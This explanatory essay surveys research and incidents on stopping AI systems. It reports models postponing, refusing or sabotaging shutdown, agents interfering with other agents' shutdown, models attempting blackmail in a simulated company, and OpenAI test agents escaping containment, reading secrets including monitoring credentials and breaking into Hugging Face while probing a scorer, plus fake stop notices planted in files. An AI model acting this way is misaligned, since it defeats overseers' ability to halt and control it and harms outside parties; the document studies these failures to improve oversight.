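Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. A model in an isolated computer environment receives arithmetic problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, it sees a notice that asking for the next one will shut down the machine. The model can ask anyway and fail to finish, or it can interfere with the shutdown and keep going.

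According to *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply to Palisade by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, OpenAI's model o3 often interfered with shutdown, sometimes even after an instruction to allow it. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered less. Palisade also told o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and it interfered in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated this test with Palisade's code and got 15 per cent in 100 runs, though with so few runs the difference could be chance.

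The Google DeepMind team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini went straight to the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
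| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except going straight to the shutdown as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit the answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs. The BlueDot participant then tried the clearer instructions on o4-mini in Palisade's environment and saw no interference in 100 runs.

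Perfect scores in samples of this size do not rule out rare failures, and Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

### Unclear instructions or a wish to survive

The team concluded that Gemini had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and could not tell which took priority. When Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning referred to a need to complete its task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This fits the team's explanation, but it also makes the experiment weaker evidence of what a model would do if it treated the shutdown as real.

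At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | If shutdown clearly has priority | If the task is already finished | If shutdown clearly has priority but the task matters far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were unclear | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The model wants to finish its task | Stops if obeying matters more to it | Stops | May carry on |
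| The model values its own survival | May carry on | May carry on | May carry on |

The results count against a strong survival drive, because all three models stopped once their work was done, even when they faced being wiped. The results do not distinguish between the other two explanations. The team raised the stakes for the model but not those of the task, which consisted of arithmetic problems throughout. The BlueDot participant lists increasing the pressure from the task as one of the next things to try.

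A commenter and one of the researchers debated this gap below the Google DeepMind post. The commenter argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence, since they reasoned that a shutdown would keep them from finishing, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed it. The researcher replied that "this shutdown will stop this task" is narrow reasoning that, together with ordinary instruction-following, explains everything the team saw, and that it differs from a general tendency to stay switched on acquired in training. The commenter answered that this narrow reasoning had worried people all along, because it applies to so many tasks.

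The commenter seems right about the theory. Omohundro's chess robot had no survival instinct either, and resisted being switched off only because it could not win while off. But the researcher is right that this experiment provides almost no evidence of a general drive.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If models fail to stop only because their instructions are unclear, developers can fix this by teaching them that a stop always comes first. If models have a goal of finishing the task, a clear instruction works only as long as their tendency to obey it is stronger than that goal.

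Even on the more reassuring explanation, stopping a model depends on wording the instruction correctly. Palisade's own follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. In the Google DeepMind team's environment, Palisade's wording also worked less well than the team's own. The models Palisade tested resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Users can't foresee every situation in which they might want to interrupt a task, and many won't think to say that stopping takes priority over finishing it. Wiener's argument assumes only a mistake in the instructions and a machine that carries on, and Google DeepMind describes the result as a sign of accident risk.

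### Stop requests during ordinary work

The arithmetic test is a single artificial scene, and later models may have met descriptions of it in training. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, present a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a test. Thornley, whose theorems about shutdown buttons prompted some of this research, is one of the co-authors. The method has three steps:

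1. Take a record of an agent doing a task, including its messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the record at some point and insert a request to stop.
3. Give this to the model under test and see how it responds.

The researchers used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involve faults in real software, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions from SWE-chat in which developers worked with a programming agent. They inserted each of six stop requests at ten points in each of these 150 records and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests were a plain "stop now" and notices of an emergency halt, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget.

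A model told to shut down could comply, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request came from its operator. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing, and continuing to work as non-compliance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
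| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low, but if a company told 10,000 agents to halt, these averages would still leave 80, 360 or 140 of them postponing, refusing or continuing to work.

The non-compliance rates also leave out cases in which the model neither registered a stop nor did anything that counted as non-compliance, for instance because its reply was empty or malformed. These made up a further 2.4 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 6.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 per cent on SWE-chat. Some of these replies may be harmless, but an operator who relies on the model to end its own run needs it to register the stop. The models did so in 96.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 90.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 96.7 per cent on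 SWE-chat. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 71.5 per cent of cases on Terminal-Bench.

A model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, as Qwen's figures show. Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much either. A side test gave 19 models SWE-bench tasks and one plain request to stop, with no way to check it. Anthropic's Opus 5 always stopped, but the same company's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44 per cent of 50 cases. Fifteen of the 19 models failed in 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

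Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, which could make all these figures too low. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate collection of transcripts from real use. Non-compliance was still lower on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, so there is no obvious sign that models stop only where the setting looks artificial. However, the three settings also differ in other ways, and the estimates may not reflect whether the tested model itself recognised a test.

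### Why the models carried on

Another model classified the explanations that models gave when they did not stop. On SWE-bench, 52 per cent of the non-compliant responses contained no explanation, and the model simply continued its technical work. Two common explanations were that finishing the task came first and that the task was nearly done. Together they account for 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 27 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 34 per cent on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

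A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of what it did, but the differences in non-compliance between the requests support the same explanation. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest (0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 per cent) when the request said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. The rates for a scheduled shutdown were 1.0, 6.4 and 1.2 per cent. A model trying to finish its task has little reason to continue if people will discard the work. The two requests also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

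On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent for stop requests in the first tenth of the record to 1.2 per cent for those in the last. One would expect this rise, because an agent close to the end of its task can finish with little further work. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance fell from 4.0 to 1.9 per cent, largely because Qwen often took early requests to be fake and did so less as the session went on.

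Some failures were misunderstandings. The budget request was a notice that 95 per cent of the allowance was gone and an order to stop at once, but some models treated it as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, in nearly half of the classified failures after a plain request to stop, the model agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing. Software that acted on that command would have left the model running.

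### Checking who sent the request

On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping, given in 39 per cent of the failures, was that the request looked suspicious. This worry is sensible because an agent reads web pages, files and messages that strangers may have written. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that material to get the agent to follow them. If an agent obeyed every message containing the word "stop", anybody who could get such a message to it could stop it.

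The usual answer in computer security is a digital signature. The operator uses a secret key to produce a code for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code belongs to that message, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model had the fingerprint of the operator's key, a short string that identifies it, before any request arrived. If the model requested a check, a controller outside its working environment examined the signature and reported the result. The signature also covered the task's identity and the time of issue, so an attacker could not reuse an old request on another task.

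Before adding the signature, the researchers sent the same requests as plain text, once per task and wording. In their headline comparison for Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 11.7 per cent of the time with a check and 47.5 per cent without one. Fable 5 failed to comply 0 per cent of the time with a check and 23 per cent without one. But in the runs without a check, they counted every response that failed to register a stop as non-compliance, including the unclear ones they had set aside in the main experiment. The table applies the same standard to both sets of runs.

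| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not register a stop, check available | Did not register a stop, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably when a check was available, though the improvement for Qwen and Fable 5 is smaller than it first appears. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because it struggled with the more complicated reply format.

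The checking itself may not have made the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost every time, even though it obtained a confirmed signature in only 7 per cent of its Terminal-Bench responses. The setup with a check also named a trusted operator and labelled each request as signed, which may have been enough to make some models stop.

Without a check, both urgent notices worked better than a plain request to stop. On Terminal-Bench, the models failed to stop for 24 per cent of the plain requests, 18 per cent of the production-failure notices and 3 per cent of the emergency-halt notices. This fits Thorstad's view that urgency gives an agent a reason to stop, although only the halt notice mentioned a human overseer, which may have helped. With a check available, the models failed to comply with 6.1 per cent of the production-failure notices on Terminal-Bench, compared with 1.7 per cent of the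 plain requests. They called the production-failure notice suspicious in 71 per cent of the cases where they did not comply with it. Fraudsters also use urgency, so an agent that has learned to distrust them may distrust a notice about a real emergency.

Some models knew that the request was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature. This sounds as though checking made things worse, but the models had a confirmed signature in 74 per cent of all SWE-chat responses, so the confirmed requests actually failed less often than the rest:

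confirmed: (1.37% × 0.608) ÷ 0.736 ≈ 1.1%

not confirmed: (1.37% × 0.392) ÷ 0.264 ≈ 2.0%

The gap was far wider for Qwen on Terminal-Bench, at 1.8 and 28.7 per cent. These figures do not establish that checking causes compliance, because models chose whether to check, and those already inclined to stop may have been more likely to check. The figures show that proof of the sender's identity removes one reason for continuing but leaves the tendency to finish the task in place.

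### Models that obey a fake request

The opposite error is to stop for someone who has no right to ask. Biyani and colleagues planted the emergency-halt notice in material that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly in code files, and gave the models no way to check it. Each model encountered 32 planted notices. The researchers also put the same notice in its usual place, at the end of the terminal's output.

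| Model | Stopped for the ordinary notice | Stopped for the planted notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% (26 of 32) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 38% (12) |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% (5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% (5) |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% (1) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% (0) |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a check trade one failure for the other. This fits Gemini, which is one of the most obedient models and also the easiest to fool, and Qwen, which can't be fooled but often ignores its real operator. With this notice, though, some models largely avoided both failures. Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every ordinary notice and ignored 27 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 obeyed almost all the ordinary notices and ignored a larger share of the planted ones. These three models seem to have judged the notice by where it appeared.

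That habit is useful but fragile, because an attacker who can put text in the right place would get past it. A signature's validity does not depend on where it appears. However, every signature that a model checked on the two benchmarks was genuine, and a model that stopped no matter who asked would have scored perfectly, so those runs cannot show whether models would use the check to catch a forgery.

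An agent can err by ignoring a real stop request or by obeying a fake one, and how much it should risk one error to avoid the other depends on the harm each would do. If ignoring a real request would do far more harm than stopping needlessly, the agent should obey even a request that is probably fake. But once attackers learn this, they have reason to send more fake requests. An agent that guards a network has a further problem, because switching it off may be the attacker's main goal.

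### Stopping another agent

Companies increasingly use some AI agents to supervise others, so the agent that receives a shutdown order may not be the one that has to stop. Amelie Knecht and three colleagues at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested 17 models in this position in September 2026. According to Financial Express, the models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents and in 8.4 per cent of control runs. An explicit order not to interfere reduced the rate, but not to zero.

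etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade-press article, reports that AI agents sabotaged shutdown in 38.3 percent of trials. This is harder to attribute to unfinished work, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents no task that a shutdown could interrupt. The agents only had to look around their environment. They interfered more when the shutdown seemed final and when there were more of them, and less when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger.

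In April, Kahn (2026) covered an earlier study of such behaviour from the University of California, Berkeley, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Duke University's account of the study offers two plainer explanations than the loyalty among machines that the headline suggests. Models may reproduce the loyalty and survival common in the human writing they learn from, or they may treat deleting a working program as a harm they were trained to avoid. Either explanation would fit the finding that it mattered whether the shutdown was final.

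Idleness may also have contributed to the interference. An agent with nothing to do except explore a place that contains a shutdown mechanism will probably focus on it. etailment reports that giving the agents an unrelated task almost completely stopped the interference, and that presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. Interference rose again when the agents' task triggered the shutdown.

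Interference could also rise with group size partly because larger groups have more agents that might interfere. If each agent independently had an 8.4 per cent chance of interfering, and one was enough to spoil a run, five agents would spoil 1 − 0.916^5 ≈ 36 per cent of runs without influencing each other. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that agents band together, though the lower rate for strangers suggests that relations between them have some effect.

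### How far unfinished work explains the results

The arithmetic test is still the clearest evidence that unfinished work causes resistance. With the same original instructions, Gemini went straight to the shutdown in 7 per cent of runs when the shutdown came before the answers were in, and in every run when it came afterwards. The models' stated reasons and the low rate of resistance for cancelled tasks in the later tests agree with this. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behaviour for an agent with a limited goal. But suspicion, misread commands and silent continuation account for much of the remaining non-compliance, and Knecht and her colleagues found interference even when there was nothing to finish.

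None of these researchers varied how the models were trained, so they don't know why the models tend to finish their tasks. Rewarding models for completed tasks is an obvious possible cause. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions. A model that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might resist more.

Their tests also begin when the request arrives, so an agent that prevented its operator from sending one would count as perfectly compliant. Anthropic came closer to testing this when it put 16 leading models in simulated companies as e-mail agents, gave them a harmless goal, and designed the scenario so that only misconduct would achieve the goal or prevent a shutdown. A LawAI commentary reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt crimes such as blackmail or corporate espionage. The result shows that models can resort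 to such crimes under pressure, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so at work, because the scenario left them few other ways to succeed.

These failures were far from catastrophic. The models were solving math problems, repairing software or exploring a sandbox, and in the largest experiment none of their commands took effect. Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seizing control implies that an agent that delays stopping to submit a bug fix might still stop when doing so would prevent a disaster, but none of these experiments tested this. The failures are still serious for anyone who relies only on asking a model to stop. On Terminal-Bench, roughly one response in ten did not register a stop even when a signature was available, so operators need a way to halt an agent without its cooperation.

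## What people need in order to stop a system

People can halt an AI agent without its cooperation by ending the program that carries out its commands, revoking its passwords or cutting its connections. To do so, they have to notice that something is wrong, know which controls to use, and have permission to use them. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, therefore treats stopping as something that institutions have to organise, and divides it into four elements:

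- *What people can interrupt:* which parts of the system they can halt, how quickly, and whether the halt itself does harm.
- *Who may do it:* who has the power to order or carry out a stop, and who can contest it.
- *What evidence is enough* to justify stopping.
- *Whose knowledge counts:* whether a bystander's judgement is sufficient or only an expert's.

An off switch provides the first element and none of the others.

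### From escalators to AI agents

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

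Stopping an escalator is the simplest of Perez's four types of stop. The button worked, anyone was allowed to press it, and the danger was visible and took no expertise to recognise, but nobody decided to stop the escalator. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but news of the death may have helped as much. Training doesn't remove the problem. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of those cases.

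The opposite mistake is to stop an escalator for no reason, which can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The other three types are harder to stop, for different reasons.

| Type | What people can stop | Who may stop it | What evidence is enough | Whose knowledge counts |
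|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings that cross limits set beforehand | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with the trains around it | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers assess it | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
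| AI agents | One part of the system at a time | Developers, users' companies and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly what the firm itself decides | Divided among developers, companies and users |

Stopping a chemical plant suddenly can cause the explosion or leak the stop was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in sequence. They depend on instruments, which they can misread. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several alarms during a gas release that killed four workers, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar fault.

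On a railway, the person who sees the danger often can't safely stop the train. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage near Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that anyone had received it.

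AI agents combine these difficulties. Perez lists six places where people can intervene: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips, and the power supply. Several firms usually control these places, and stopping one can leave the others running. The program may still carry out commands it has already received after the provider switches off the model, and it may find another connection if a company closes one.

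An agent can also resist being stopped, as some models did in the shutdown experiments, or stop when the wrong person tells it to. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative powers.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one separately under written rules, and he excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80 per cent.

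A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, so four-fifths of harmful systems did not necessarily stay in use. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. This counts as an incident without a stop.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies and other private organisations accounted for 76, for instance by withdrawing a product. Regulators and governments accounted for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

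For each incident in which nobody stopped the system, Perez asked whether someone could have used an existing stop and, if not, whether they lacked the legal authority or the technology. The table gives counts derived from his published figures. "Assistive" systems help a person decide, while "agentic" systems, such as driverless cars and patrolling robots, pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision.

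| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was authority in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm, 90 per cent of societal harm and 83 per cent of informational harm, such as deepfakes, but only 20 per cent of physical harm. Perez concludes that most harmful systems have nobody entitled to stop them, while vehicles, robots and other agents more often lack a means of being stopped.

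In the largest group of agentic incidents in his figures, 47 of the 120, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. The escalator case had the same problem, and neither new technology nor new legal powers would necessarily solve it.

Only two incidents in the set involved a system that resisted being stopped, and neither is much like the shutdown experiments. In 2022, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

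### How far to trust the coding

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the incidents. That sounds better than it is, because most incidents had no stop, and two coders who chose that answer most of the time would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

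The published kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed by chance about 63 per cent of the time, since (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46. The models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop would have been feasible, and kappa was 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided those about agents and physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard cases, and changed the answer for five.

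The finding that few incidents involved a stop is fairly secure. It holds when the analysis includes only incidents on which both models agreed, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 per cent. But the database lists things that went wrong, and people are unlikely to report a case where an operator stopped a system before it did any harm.

The division between missing authority and missing technology is much less certain, partly because there is no measure of agreement for it. One coding rule put harmful AI-generated content on platforms under missing authority, even though, according to the same rules, platforms can't reliably screen such content beforehand. Someone who considered the technical limit more important would classify many of these cases as missing technology.

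It is sometimes unclear whether a case shows a lack of authority. Perez's main example of this is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a challenge to it in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it, with cautions. One could as easily say that the court had the authority to stop its use and chose not to.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

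Perez's data end in May 2026. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

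Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Hugging Face's account, which Dubach summarises in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. An OpenAI team notices some of this, and some forbidden internet access. |
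| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run that is using the store as a message board. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the store offline after the agents' activity has made it fail, and revokes their credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
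| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing its source. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own systems. |
| 20 July | The companies compare their evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running. |
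| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version from the same family of models, which it had missed. |

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems two days after the agents got in, and a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. Two days is a quick response for a security team, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative control over several groups of machines. OpenAI blocked the test 23 days after its staff first traced suspicious activity to it.

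Hugging Face could see the damage and close its own systems, but it could not halt the agents. OpenAI could have halted them at any time, but it did not know that they were attacking another company.

On 27 June, OpenAI had the technical means to stop the run, and staff were already investigating, but they did not think they had enough evidence to justify stopping it. Suspicious behaviour is a weak signal in a test that asks a model to attack software, and staff may have taken it for part of the exercise, much as the staff at La Porte took their alarms for a familiar fault. OpenAI also reports that when the tests resumed in July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios reported on those signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before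 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the decision on 27 June and the shutdowns after 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

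### Which of the conditions held

The agents acted automatically, since no person approved their steps. They were also goal-directed. After OpenAI took the store offline and closed the routes it knew about, they found another way onto the internet within three days of the shutdown.

The agents' goal, however, was not unbounded in the usual sense. Each ExploitGym task has a definite end, and nobody had asked them to acquire as much access as possible. They went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold material about their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to copy the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

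The old claim therefore includes an unnecessary condition, that the goal be open-ended. These agents had a limited task and still caused serious trouble, because their goal, like that of the sorcerer's broom, didn't limit the means they used, and the barriers around them failed. Replacing an open-ended goal with a limited one would not have prevented this incident.

The stop failed mainly because it came too late and because the people who could halt the agents lacked the information to do so. The agents got around restrictions on their access, but OpenAI's account of the shutdowns describes no agent that resisted the shutdown of its own run. Most of the work was finding everything that was still running and everything earlier runs had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of the store.

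Axios reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. That kind of access might let an agent interfere with the alerts people rely on to decide whether to stop it.

### A government orders a withdrawal

A month earlier, people had stopped two models within hours, although nobody had shown that either had done any harm. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which was restricted to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its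 users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The technical means of stopping the system worked, but they were too crude to restrict only foreigners, as the order required, so everyone lost access. The other elements were in dispute. No American law specifically allowed the government to stop an AI system, so it used its export powers. It cited a method of getting around the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that the government had not shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process based on technical facts.

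Anthropic trained a new filter against the method, and access returned in stages until 1 July. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of gradual, conditional reopening.

In the June case, the government knew which company to order and that company obeyed, but it was unclear whether the evidence justified a stop. In the July case, few people would have disputed the need to stop a break-in, but nobody knew which company to tell until 20 July. Cutting users off from a model, as the June order did, is also simpler than tracking down agents already at work on other people's computers.

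### What the rules require

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. Three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment and education. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. Under Article 26(5), a company using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Public authorities may not press the button themselves, but they can order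 a system off the market, and the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

South Korea and Vietnam give public bodies a more direct role. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution is set up to use it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must act after a serious incident, suspending the system if necessary, and state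 agencies can require a suspension.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In California, and in New York from January 2027, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither state's law gives anyone the power to halt a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

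Two members of the House of Representatives proposed a federal power on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, as announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would not give the government a switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains how it would work:

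1. Developers of the largest commercial systems would have to maintain the ability to restrict access, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a system down completely.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples are a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of damage.
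3. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a full shutdown would not normally come first.
4. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. Officials could then check.

The bill was still with a House subcommittee in early October and is not law. Its thresholds may also exclude the kind of model that prompted it. The bill would cover a company only if it offered the system to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal use only.

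Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

### Objections to a legal power to stop

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a law like this bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. The events of July support him, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before anyone could have addressed an order to OpenAI.

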